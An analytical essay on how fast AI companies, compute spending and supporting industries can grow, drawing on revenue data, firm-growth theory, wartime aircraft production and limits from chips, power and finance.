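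Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the previous twelve months, while its staff grew 2.7-fold over the same year, to about 5,300. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, so new customers account for less than half of the increase in revenue.

OpenAI has published no such accounts, and its reported figures come from unnamed people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at 10 billion dollars, nearly three times that of a year earlier. For the annual run rate at the end of September, Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cites reports of both 50 billion and 70 billion. The lower figure fits the quarterly total far better. A run rate of 70 billion means revenue of 5.8 billion in September, which leaves 4.2 billion for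 July and August together, less than OpenAI's revenue for an average two months of the previous quarter. With a run rate of 50 billion, monthly revenue could have been about 2.5, 3.3 and 4.2 billion.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was flat for two months and that its quarterly results were almost 20% below internal projections. No other report confirms this. If it is right, the two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion at the end of October, 4.4 times its level at the start of the year, and had grown since August at a pace of roughly 2.5-fold a year. That is about a third of the rate earlier in 2026, but still very fast for businesses of that size.

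Adding the two companies' revenues together also mixes two accounting methods. When a customer buys through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only its share. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, but it distorts growth rates only if the proportion of sales through cloud providers changes.

Forecasts of this growth have a mixed record. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to revenue, of 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and 10-fold for Anthropic, and expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI in August 2026. The two were about level by the end of March, earlier than the central estimate but within its 90% interval of February 2026 to April 2027. The companies had expected much slower growth in 2026, about 2.2-fold for OpenAI and fourfold or less for Anthropic, but Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in ten months. Over one year, the simple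 trend was more accurate than the companies' own forecasts, much as cost models were more accurate than experts on energy. If the trend continued, however, Anthropic's revenue would exceed the world economy before 2031.

### What two successful companies can show

OpenAI and Anthropic show that such growth is possible. Anthropic is on course to increase its booked revenue from under 5 billion dollars in 2025 to over 50 billion in 2026. The fastest companies on Epoch AI's list took several years to grow that much. A zero in a base-rate table therefore does not prove that something cannot happen.

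People write about OpenAI and Anthropic because they succeeded, so these two cannot show how often companies grow this fast. According to You and Bye, every other company devoted to developing AI models had a run rate below 1 billion dollars in late 2025 or 2026. Combining OpenAI and Anthropic removes the effect of one taking customers from the other, but it still leaves out the companies that fell behind. An AI developer picked at random in 2022 would most likely have been one of those.

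Neither company has ten years of sales yet, and when they do, their low starting points will inflate their ten-year growth rates. OpenAI's revenue was 28 million dollars in 2022. It should be around 32 billion in 2026, if the first quarter matched the average quarter of 2025 and the fourth matches a run rate of 50 billion. If revenue then stayed at 32 billion until 2032, OpenAI's average growth over the decade would still be 102% a year, even though its revenue had not grown since 2026.

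Mauboussin and Callahan recommend starting from the base rate and updating it with Bayes' theorem as results arrive. In terms of odds, the theorem is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{goal met})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{goal missed})}$$

This example assumes that OpenAI's chance of reaching 200 billion dollars in 2030 starts at one in a thousand, and that half of all companies that meet such a goal begin with a year like a 2.5-fold rise in 2026. After such a rise, the chance would be 33% if only one in a thousand of the companies that miss the goal also begin that way, but only 2.4% if one in fifty do.

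Which figure is more accurate depends on how often companies grow rapidly and then stall, and there are only a handful of cases to judge from. Epoch AI found four American companies whose annual revenue rose from under $1 billion to over $10 billion within three years: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Only Google reached $100 billion, and the others had yet to pass $40 billion by late 2025. Three companies more than doubled their revenue in a year when it was already above $10 billion. NVIDIA did so twice, but revenue at Gilead Sciences and Cheniere soon levelled off and declined. Forecasters therefore have to choose between thousands of records of mostly ordinary companies and about half a dozen cases that resemble OpenAI.

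OpenAI would have to grow by 65% a year for three years to go from about 32 billion dollars in sales in 2026 to 145 billion in 2029. Of the companies that started with more than 25 billion dollars in sales, 0.3% have grown by over 45% a year for three years after inflation. Growth this fast is very unlikely on the base rate alone, but much more likely than the nearly impossible original goal, because OpenAI has already achieved much of the required growth in one very good year.

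Investors value Anthropic at about 1.4 trillion dollars, which implies a forecast of its growth. If they want a return of 10% a year, and the company is worth five times its annual revenue in ten years, its revenue would have to reach about 730 billion dollars by then, ignoring dividends and new shares. That means growing by about 25% a year from October's run rate, or 35% a year from its revenue of roughly 35 billion dollars in the twelve months to September. Only 0.2% of companies starting with revenue above 25 billion dollars have grown by 20% to 25% a year after inflation over ten years, and practically none have grown faster.

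## Why the growth of organisations slows

Sales records show that large companies grow more slowly than small ones, but they don't show why. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that the cause is inside the company, in a shortage of experienced managers' time.

### Managers who have to train managers

*The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) sets out Edith Penrose's argument. Experienced managers run the existing business, plan each expansion and train the people who will manage it. A company can hire outsiders, but they are of limited use until they learn how that company works. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, so they have to learn it by working with people who already have it.

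Suppose each experienced manager can train one newcomer every four years alongside other duties. The management team can then grow by at most about 25% a year, or ninefold in a decade. If the company expands faster, its new managers are badly prepared and its experienced ones have less time to train others, so its growth then tends to slow. Economists call this the Penrose effect.

The Penrose effect limits how fast a company can grow, but it doesn't explain why that limit would fall as the company gets bigger. A company with a thousand managers also has a thousand people who can train new ones. The effect can therefore explain a pause after a burst of growth, but not why the largest companies grow so slowly.

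Tan and Mahoney describe the early tests as "supportive, but not robust". Two of them found that American chains grew faster by franchising than by opening their own outlets, presumably because each franchisee supplies a manager. Tan and Mahoney's own earlier study, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), found that rapid expansion by Japanese companies in the United States reduced their growth in the next period. The effect appeared in industries where much of the knowledge was unwritten and where globalisation and union membership were high.

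The largest test, *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026), covers 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019 and repeats a 2011 study of 11,525 Swedish firms. It separates staff whom a firm hired from staff who arrived through takeovers. When hiring raised a firm's growth by 10 percentage points in one year, its growth the next year was about 4.4 points lower.

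Part of that effect may be a statistical artefact. The study compares each firm with its own average, and a typical firm contributes only about five yearly growth figures. If one of the five is 10 points above the average, the other four must average 2.5 points below it, whether or not managers are scarce. This could account for roughly half of the 4.4 points. It could also explain why the effect looks stronger in small firms (5.0 points) than in large ones (3.0), since small firms have shorter records. The result does not contradict the weak persistence of sales growth in American companies, because that finding came from comparing companies with each other.

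Takeovers might offer a way around the limit, because they bring in managers who already know their part of the business. In Sweden, firms that had just made acquisitions hired faster the next year. In the Netherlands, such firms hired slightly more slowly at first, and faster only two to four years after the takeover. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues suggest that merging two organisations initially takes up managers' time and frees some only later.

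Organisations can grow very fast despite the Penrose effect. After Anthropic's staff grew 2.7-fold, at least 63% of its employees had been there for less than a year. Its revenue could grow even faster because serving another customer mostly takes computing power.

### The cost of coordination

A company of $n$ people has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs of people. Ten people make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500, so the number of pairs grows about a hundredfold each time the company grows tenfold.

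If every pair of people in a team has to talk for ten minutes a week, each member of a team of ten spends an hour and a half talking. In a team of 121, each spends 20 hours, or half of a 40-hour week. The team gets the most other work done at about this size, because any further recruit would take up at least as much of the others' working time as he or she adds. At 241 people, talking would fill everyone's week.

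Hierarchy makes most conversations between staff unnecessary. If every manager has ten subordinates, a thousand workers need 111 managers in three layers. If people talk only to their own manager, their subordinates and the colleagues who share their manager, 6,105 pairs of people would talk to each other, compared with 616,605 if everyone talked to everyone else.

To get this saving, the company has to pay one manager for every nine workers. A message between workers in different divisions may also have to go up to the head of the company and down again, which takes six handovers. If each handover loses a tenth of the content, only 53% arrives. A company ten times as large needs another layer of managers, which adds two handovers, so only 43% arrives. The head of the larger company has no more hours in the week, so decisions that only the head can make take longer.

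The best-known rule about the time lost to training and coordination comes from software development. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. People who know the project must train the newcomers, as in Penrose's argument, and each newcomer adds to the number of pairs of people who may need to communicate. For example, suppose that five programmers have eight weeks of work left, and two newcomers need six weeks of training that occupies one of the five full-time. The project then takes 8.3 weeks. If thirty weeks of work were left, the same two newcomers would shorten it to 24 weeks, so Brooks's law applies to projects near their end.

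In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tested a related claim, that people in larger teams each produce less. They used public records of 201 open-source projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found that doubling a team reduced average output per member by 22% to 30%, with the pattern of collaboration held constant, so total output rose by 40% to 56%. If the relation holds over a wider range, a team ten times as large produces about three to four times as much.

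Other studies of similar data have found that larger teams are more productive per member. Gote and colleagues attribute this partly to poor selection of projects. Most projects on GitHub are tiny, so a random sample provides little evidence about large teams, and output per member may rise at first as very small teams grow. On two of the eight measures Gote and colleagues used, output per member peaked at teams of 7 or 19 before falling, though the peak disappeared once they controlled for how the members worked together.

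Their own estimate also has a weakness, because they count everyone who changed the code within a 42-week window as a team member. Popular projects may attract many volunteers who correct one error and leave, which would lower average output per person even if coordination took no time. Schweik, English and colleagues, in *Brooks' versus Linus' Law*, found that open-source projects with more programmers were more likely to succeed. That is compatible with lower output per person, and success may also attract programmers.

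### Customers and rivals

Even a perfectly coordinated company needs buyers. If it starts with a share $s$ of its market and grows at a yearly rate $g$ while the market grows at $m$, it will have the whole market after

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln\big((1+g)/(1+m)\big)}$$

The table applies this to a company with $10 billion in sales, first in a $50 billion market that grows 5% a year, and then in a world economy of about $120 trillion that grows 3% a year.

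| Company's yearly growth | Years to fill a $50 billion market | Years to fill the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8%, the average for large companies | 212 | 350 |
| 20% | 12 | 61 |
| 37%, the rate of NVIDIA's best chips per dollar | 6 | 33 |

Sales include what a company pays its suppliers, so they could in principle exceed the size of the economy. Doubling the limit to allow for this gives a company growing at 20% a year less than five more years of growth. A company can grow as fast as computing per dollar for a decade, but only by entering new markets, and it runs out of these within a few decades. The size of the economy doesn't limit computing per dollar in this way, because it is a ratio and can rise without anyone buying more.

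Growth usually slows well before a company has every potential customer. Sales of durable goods can even fall. If 100 million households each buy a machine over five years, the maker sells 20 million a year. If the machines last ten years, it then sells only 10 million replacements a year.

High profits also attract rivals, who can copy a successful product without repeating all the failed attempts behind it. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to customers through lower prices. A technology can therefore improve enormously while its producers grow much less.

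### How profits rise with size

Geoffrey West, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, is known for finding simple mathematical relations between the size of animals or cities and their other properties. His group extended this work to companies. Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, used the accounts of 31,553 companies listed in the United States between 1950 and 2018, and 3,160 in China between 1996 and 2020. With $A$ for a company's assets and $I$ for its yearly profit after all costs, the American data gave

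$$I = c\,A^{0.85}$$

where $c$ is a constant. A company with ten times the assets therefore earns only about seven times the profit. The exponent for China was almost the same, at 0.83.

Assets grow through profits that the company keeps and through new borrowing. American companies of all sizes owed about half the value of their assets, so each dollar of profit supported about two dollars of new assets. That gives a growth rate of

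$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \approx 2c\,A^{-0.15}$$

which falls by 29% with every tenfold increase in assets. Growth of this kind never stops, but it is slower than exponential. Zhang and colleagues find that assets rise roughly as $t^{5.8}$, where $t$ is an effective age that they infer from a company's size. Between effective ages of 20 and 30, assets grow about tenfold. Between 50 and 60 they grow 2.9-fold, and between 100 and 110 only 1.7-fold.

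The shape of the growth curve depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.85, assets would rise as $t^{10}$, and if it were exactly 1, growth would be exponential, as under Gibrat's law. The analysis covers only companies in profit. Small companies make losses more often, so excluding losses could make them look more profitable than they are and lower the exponent. However, Zhang and colleagues report that including losses changes the exponents very little.

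The scaling law's predictions of company assets closely match the actual figures, but even a crude model would be nearly correct, because company sizes range over many orders of magnitude and most companies change little in size from one year to the next. The sales records of Mauboussin and colleagues provide a harder test. In those records, companies with about $1 billion in sales had median growth of 5.7% a year. The scaling law predicts about 3.1% for companies sixty times as large, but the median for companies with over $50 billion in sales was 1.1%. The comparison is rough because one study measures assets and the other sales, but it suggests that large companies slow down more than the law predicts.

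Zhang and colleagues do not know why the exponent is below 1. They suggest that the reason may be the internal structure of companies, the strength of competition, or the size of the market. The founding and closing of companies, which their theory leaves out, probably explain how the whole market can grow exponentially when the average company does not.

### Productivity, the fairer comparison

Computing per dollar measures efficiency, so its closest counterpart is total factor productivity (output for given labour and capital) rather than company size. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), this rose 0.9% a year in American business outside farming between 1987 and 2025. Output per hour rose 2.0% a year, partly because workers had more equipment and better education. Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5%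 a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The latest yearly rise, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is close to the long-run average.

The best companies improve faster than the average, though not by much. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), Dan Andrews and colleagues at the OECD compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the rest. Among manufacturers, output per worker grew by 2.8% a year at the leading firms between 2001 and 2013, compared with 0.6% at the others.

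| Efficiency | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, American business | 0.9% | 77 years | 1.09 |
| Output per hour, American business | 2.0% | 35 years | 1.22 |
| Output per worker, leading manufacturers | 2.8% | 25 years | 1.32 |
| Computing per dollar, NVIDIA's best chips | 37% | 2.2 years | 23 |

Official statistics may miss some improvements in quality, especially in services. But even if they missed two percentage points of growth every year, total factor productivity would rise only 1.33-fold in a decade, so the gap with computing is real. Organisations design and make the chips, however, so the last row also shows what some organisations achieved with a product that had unusual room for improvement.

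Many companies could improve a good deal by copying others. The economist Chad Syverson found that, in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.9 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If the less productive plant improved by 0.9% a year, it would take more than seventy years to reach the other's current level. The performance per dollar of NVIDIA's best chips improves by the same factor in about two years.

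Differences in management might explain part of the gap, and an experiment in India tested this. *Does management matter?* (Bloom, 2011) describes how twenty textile firms with about 300 employees each received an assessment of their management and then four months of free advice from a large consulting firm. The full study, which has the same title, compared randomly chosen plants that got the advice with a control group. Productivity at the advised plants rose by 17% in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller stocks of materials. Within three years, the firms that received the advice had opened more plants.

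Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of well-run and badly run firms, although twenty firms in one industry is a small sample. A gain of 17% equals more than seventeen years of average productivity growth, but about six months of progress in chips. The gain is also hard to repeat, because the consultants taught practices that were already standard elsewhere. When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The most common reasons included managers leaving and directors lacking time, the shortages Penrose described.

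### If software did much of the work

The limit on training depends most directly on human staff. Every new manager has to learn how the company works, and takes that knowledge with them when they leave. If an AI system learned this once, the company could run as many copies as its computing power allowed. But people would still have to approve important plans. If they did a twentieth of the work that managers do now, the same managers could run a company up to twenty times as large. To grow further, the company would again have to find and train more managers. Software would then allow a large one-time increase in size without changing the long-run limit on the growth rate. The limit would disappear only if people were no longer needed for any of the work.

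Coordination would take less time too, but the number of pairs would still grow faster than the number of software agents. If each conversation in the earlier example took one minute instead of ten, the most productive team would have about 1,200 members instead of about 120. A larger company would still need a hierarchy, though software could pass messages through it faster and probably with fewer losses.

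It is harder to predict how profits would scale. If the exponent of 0.85 reflects the difficulty of running a large organisation, better software could bring it closer to 1. If it reflects competition, software would make little difference.

Customers and rivals would still limit the growth of a company that automated its work. Automating a seller's offices does not increase its buyers' budgets, and rivals can often buy the same software. Rivals might even imitate a successful company faster, since software is easier to copy than the habits of a well-run workforce. A company that replaced most of its staff would need chips and electricity instead of recruits, so its growth would depend on how fast other industries could supply them.

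## How fast industries and spending can expand

Physical industries such as chip making and electricity tend to grow fast while they are small and more slowly once they are a noticeable part of the economy. Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, then at the oil company Shell, described this pattern for energy in *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009). In the twentieth century, new energy technologies grew about tenfold a decade, or 26% a year, until they supplied about 1% of the world's energy. After that, their output grew roughly linearly until each settled at its market share.

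Unlike a large industry, a small one can double in size without straining the supply of workers, steel or credit. Sales can also fall once a market is full, as they do for durable household goods. An energy industry that grew by 26% a year until it supplied half the market would then be installing about 10% of total capacity each year. If power plants last 40 years, replacing old plants in a full market would take only a quarter of that, so investors have good reason to stop adding factories well before the market fills.

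### Wind and solar power

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues tested the pattern on newer technologies in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021). They fitted S-curves to wind and solar growth in the 60 largest electricity markets and looked for countries where growth had stopped accelerating. At its fastest, onshore wind typically added 0.8% of a country's total electricity supply per year, and solar 0.6%. If the yearly addition stays constant, the percentage growth rate falls. Adding 0.8 points a year is 20% growth for a technology that supplies 4% of electricity, but 5% for one that supplies 16%.

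Small countries had higher peaks, such as 2.6% a year for wind in Ireland. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' summary published by the Breakthrough Institute, reports that solar in large countries rarely exceeded Japan's peak of 1.1% a year. Countries that started later did not grow faster, although they could buy cheaper equipment. The researchers think that the obstacles that delayed these countries, such as unfavourable politics, also slowed their growth once they had started.

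Solar power has since exceeded those peaks. Figures from the energy research group Ember imply that it added about 1.5% of the world's electricity supply in 2024, and about 2.5% of China's. The fitted curves evidently levelled off too soon, which is the bias Sandberg and colleagues found in early S-curve fits. The 1% threshold of Kramer and Haigh has not fitted solar well either. If one counts the fuel that power stations would otherwise have burned, solar reached 1% of world energy around 2018, and its output still grew by about 24% a year over the next six years. Growth does slow with size, but neither study reliably predicts when.

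### American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

In January 1939 American factories made 143 military aircraft, and five years later they made twice that number every day, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). Over the full years, output rose from about 2,100 military planes in 1939 to 96,000 in 1944, or by 114% a year. The planes also became larger. *The Production Record*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, gives several measures of the growth from 1940:

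| Measure | 1940 | 1944 | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | About 6,000 | 96,000 | 16-fold |
| Weight of aircraft | 25 million pounds | 1,101 million pounds | 45-fold |
| Engine horsepower | 16 million | 431 million | 27-fold |
| Value | $0.55 billion | $16.7 billion | 30-fold |
| Workers | – | – | About 16-fold |
| Factory floor space | – | – | About 12-fold |

Aircraft output by weight grew 159% a year, faster than Anthropic's staff but slower than its revenue. Most of the 45-fold increase came from hiring, as the workforce grew 16-fold while output per worker nearly tripled. Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, reports a larger gain in output per worker, from 21 pounds of airframe a month in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944. The 1941 figure is probably low because companies were then hiring ahead of production.

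Lack of money did not limit expansion for long. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, reports that the government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants. Many private companies had been unwilling to risk building on that scale. In the summer of 1940 they feared that a short emergency would leave them with surplus factories, and they asked to write off new plants against tax in five years instead of sixteen to twenty. The War Department had signed contracts for 33 planes seven weeks after Congress voted money for 4,000.

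The industry also took over existing capacity elsewhere. Levenson found that, at the peak, car companies managed half of all workers in aircraft engine plants. Manufacturers had relied on craftsmen to fit each plane together by hand, but they switched to assembly lines that unskilled workers could run. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

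Even so, new factories took a long time to start producing. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, not one of the new combat aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. The boom of 1942 relied on extensions to older plants. British and French orders had paid for many of these extensions before America entered the war. Managers were also scarce, as one would expect from Penrose's argument. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 at the end of 1943. According to a study cited in the official history, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the speed of expansion.

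In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to build them. The industry made nearly twice that number in 1944 alone. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) suggests one reason such estimates can be too low, which is that plants become more productive when demand rises. The military may have sent more orders to plants that were already productive, so Ilzetzki used changes in demand that came from military strategy, such as a shift from fighters to bombers. He measured them by the output of all other plants making the same type of plane. Each extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a per cent. The gains were considerably larger in plants already running close to capacity, which had the strongest reason to find better methods.

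But this case is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy can grow. Aircraft purchases peaked at 10% of pre-war national output, and the workers and machines came from other industries. Total American output grew by about 15% a year between 1940 and 1944, even though many unemployed people were available to work. The aircraft boom also ended quickly. In 1944 the number of planes rose by only 12%, and the military cut its orders because it needed no more.

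### Splitting the growth of computing power

Growth in the computing power that companies buy each year is the product of two factors:

$$\text{growth in computing power bought} = \text{growth in spending}\times\text{growth in price-performance}$$

Training compute depends on a third factor, the length of the training run, because a longer run gets more computation from the same chips. The table assumes that price-performance improves by 40% a year, the upper end of the long-run estimates for hardware.

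| Quantity | Total growth per year | From price-performance | From longer runs | From spending | Spending's share, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 58% |
| Installed stock of AI chips | 3.3-fold | 1.4 | – | 2.4 | 72% |
| New AI computing capacity | 2.5-fold | 1.4 | – | 1.8 | 63% |

Spending accounts for more than half of the growth in every row. In the first row, spending is the cost of the hardware used for a run. In the second, it is the value of all installed chips at current prices, and in the third, it is the cost of new chips.

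*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives the growth rate for the stock of AI compute, based on Epoch AI data since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. Newer Epoch AI figures show that quarterly additions to the stock grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A stock is the sum of past additions, so if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth of the stock will slow towards the same rate. It has already slowed a little, to a tripling in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

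In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Companies must have added the equivalent of about 10 million H100s in 2025. If they added 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total would reach about 40 million by the end of the year.

Two checks support the split. First, dividing the 2.5-fold growth in new capacity by price-performance implies that spending rose by about 79% a year, or 68% with Epoch AI's newer price-performance figure, and the largest buyers planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026. Second, the largest data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. Those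 rates, 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, imply that computing per watt rose by 43% a year, close to Rahman's estimate of 40% for chips.

The contribution of longer training runs is less certain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs. But runs have lengthened only 1.4-fold a year while training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, so their share is about a fifth on a logarithmic scale. Another Epoch AI analysis attributes 40% to 48% of the growth to using more chips. Higher spending accounts for a larger share than that because each chip has also become more expensive.

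### Why training runs stop getting longer

A developer who wants a finished model by a certain date can start early, or wait and use better chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate $g$ and the run lasts $L$ years, the effective computation it achieves is proportional to

$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

This is largest when $L = 1/g$. If chips improve by 40% a year and software improves threefold, $g = \ln(1.4\times 3) = 1.44$, so the best run length is about 0.7 years, or eight months. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop lengthening, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers buy chips even faster.

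Training compute has also grown faster than the stock of chips, so the largest training run uses a rising share of that stock. If the largest run used 1% of the world's chips today and both trends continued, the largest run in 7 to 11 years would need all of them.

### How long spending can grow

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. Not all of this money pays for AI, and many other companies are building data centres too, but it is the largest single part of the spending. At 77% a year it would soon reach limits of different kinds:

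| Limit | Amount per year | Years until spending reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of American output, similar to aircraft's wartime share | $3.2 trillion | 2.6 |
| 5% of world output | $6 trillion | 3.7 |
| All investment in the world | About $30 trillion | 6.5 |
| World output | $120 trillion | 9 |

The level of spending in the last row is impossible, since people also need to buy food, so this part of the trend must slow within a decade, whatever happens to AI. At such a high growth rate, errors in the starting point have little effect on the dates. An extra $50 billion in 2026 would bring every date forward by about six weeks, and a world economy twice as large would delay the last one by only 15 months.

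When spending stops outgrowing the economy, purchases of computing power will grow only a little faster than price-performance. Replacing old chips will also take up a larger share of new capacity. If chips last five years and annual additions grow 2.5-fold a year, replacement takes only about 1% of new capacity. If additions stayed constant, replacement would take all of it and the stock would stop growing, as in the energy industry, where the market is full.

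### Memory, factories, power and money

Suppliers' capacity limits expansion in the nearer term. AI chips need stacks of fast memory that use about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so rising AI demand causes shortages for other buyers. In October 2025 the memory maker SK Hynix said it had sold all its 2026 output. In December 2025 its rival Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of what some important customers wanted. Micron expected the first output from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027 and from its New York plant around 2030.

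New processor factories are just as slow to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. TSMC also plans more cautiously than its customers. In January 2026 it expected its capital spending to rise by about 27% to 37% that year, and its revenue from AI processors to grow by somewhat under 60% a year between 2024 and 2029. If price-performance improved by 40% a year, that revenue growth would increase computing power about 2.2-fold a year, slightly less than the recent 2.5-fold.

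Chip makers can increase AI chip production faster than they expand their factories by shifting existing capacity to AI, much as car makers switched to making aircraft. AI processors brought in somewhat under a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If AI revenue grew by 77% a year and total revenue by 30%, AI would account for all of TSMC's revenue in five to six years, and further growth would then require new plants. For now, supply can still rise sharply. The chip designer Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

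Electricity is a tighter limit in some places than in others. AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, demand will rise about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, it would equal America's average electricity use in under seven years and the world's in about ten. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. According to Berkeley Lab, a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its application for a grid connection. By late 2025, the turbine maker GE Vernova had sold nearly all the gas turbines it could make up to 2028. Developers have found ways around the queues, such as running their own generators on site. The power record for a single data centre was still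 doubling every ten months in September 2026, so electricity had not yet stopped the largest projects.

Financing may be the first limit on this spending. The four companies' operations brought in roughly $580 billion of cash in 2025, less than they planned to invest in 2026. If that cash grew by 20% a year and capital spending by 77%, they would have to raise about $1.3 trillion from outside in 2028 alone. For comparison, all American companies issued about $2 trillion of bonds in 2024. Rapid growth in AI revenue could close part of the gap, but the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was only about $131 billion in October. Aircraft makers in 1940 faced a similar risk of being left with surplus factories. Private money and foreign orders paid for their first expansion, but the government had to finance most of the much larger one that followed.

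### Automated labour

All these limits are based on an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that AI could raise that rate. An economy can invest its output in more machines, but it cannot quickly add more workers. If AI systems and robots could do essentially all human work, it could invest in additional labour too, which would produce more output to invest. Forethought expects the growth rate to keep rising, and estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after such AI arrives. An economy that doubled every year could support spending growth of 77% a year for as long as the doubling lasted.

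A simple equation shows how much would have to change. If $K$ is the stock of capital, $Y$ yearly output, $s$ the share of output that people reinvest and $\delta$ the rate at which capital wears out, capital grows at the rate

$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K}-\delta$$

Forethought puts the world's capital at about four times its yearly output, so yearly output per unit of capital, $Y/K$, is 0.25. If 5% of capital wears out each year, capital would grow at only 20% a year even if people consumed nothing. Doubling in a year requires a continuous growth rate of 69%, so each unit of capital would have to produce about three times as much, again with nothing consumed. Abundant labour could provide some of this increase, for instance by running factories around the clock. In a standard model where labour receives 60% of income, tripling output from the same capital takes about six times as much labour.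 But if each machine already has all the workers it can use, extra labour adds nothing, and faster growth would need better machines.

Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much, as Forethought acknowledges. One common objection is that the slowest necessary step limits the pace of growth. Forethought considers a version of this, that no country can make chips without foreign suppliers, and replies that a leading country could accept a temporary loss of output while it rebuilt the missing steps. That reply concerns rivalry between countries and leaves open how long the rebuilding would take. Forethought is more troubled that lagging countries can copy technology without repeating the research, which would make it hard for one country to pull away. This weakens the case for a single dominant economy, but not for faster growth worldwide.

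The argument requires much faster growth when applied to a single company. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on advanced AI, $1 trillion of physical capital, and nine months before rivals catch up. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. Forethought would bet against that happening immediately after human-level AI, though it now thinks a burst of software progress beforehand would make it more plausible.

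The wartime record offers evidence both for and against rapid expansion. Automated labour would relieve the shortages of workers and managers that held back aircraft production, and an industry under pressure turned out to have far more capacity than economists had thought possible. But even with almost unlimited money, new plants took two years or more to reach full output, and the whole economy grew at a small fraction of the aircraft industry's rate. Automated builders might shorten construction times, but people and existing factories would have to make the first large stock of robots, and they would face the same shortages of chips, power and finance.

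## Multiplying hardware, software and spending over a decade

The limits on factories, power and finance all restrain spending, but spending is only one source of growth in AI systems. If it stopped rising tomorrow, a dollar would still buy more computation each year, and better software would still get more out of each operation. Effective compute combines all three:

$$\text{effective compute} = S\times H\times A$$

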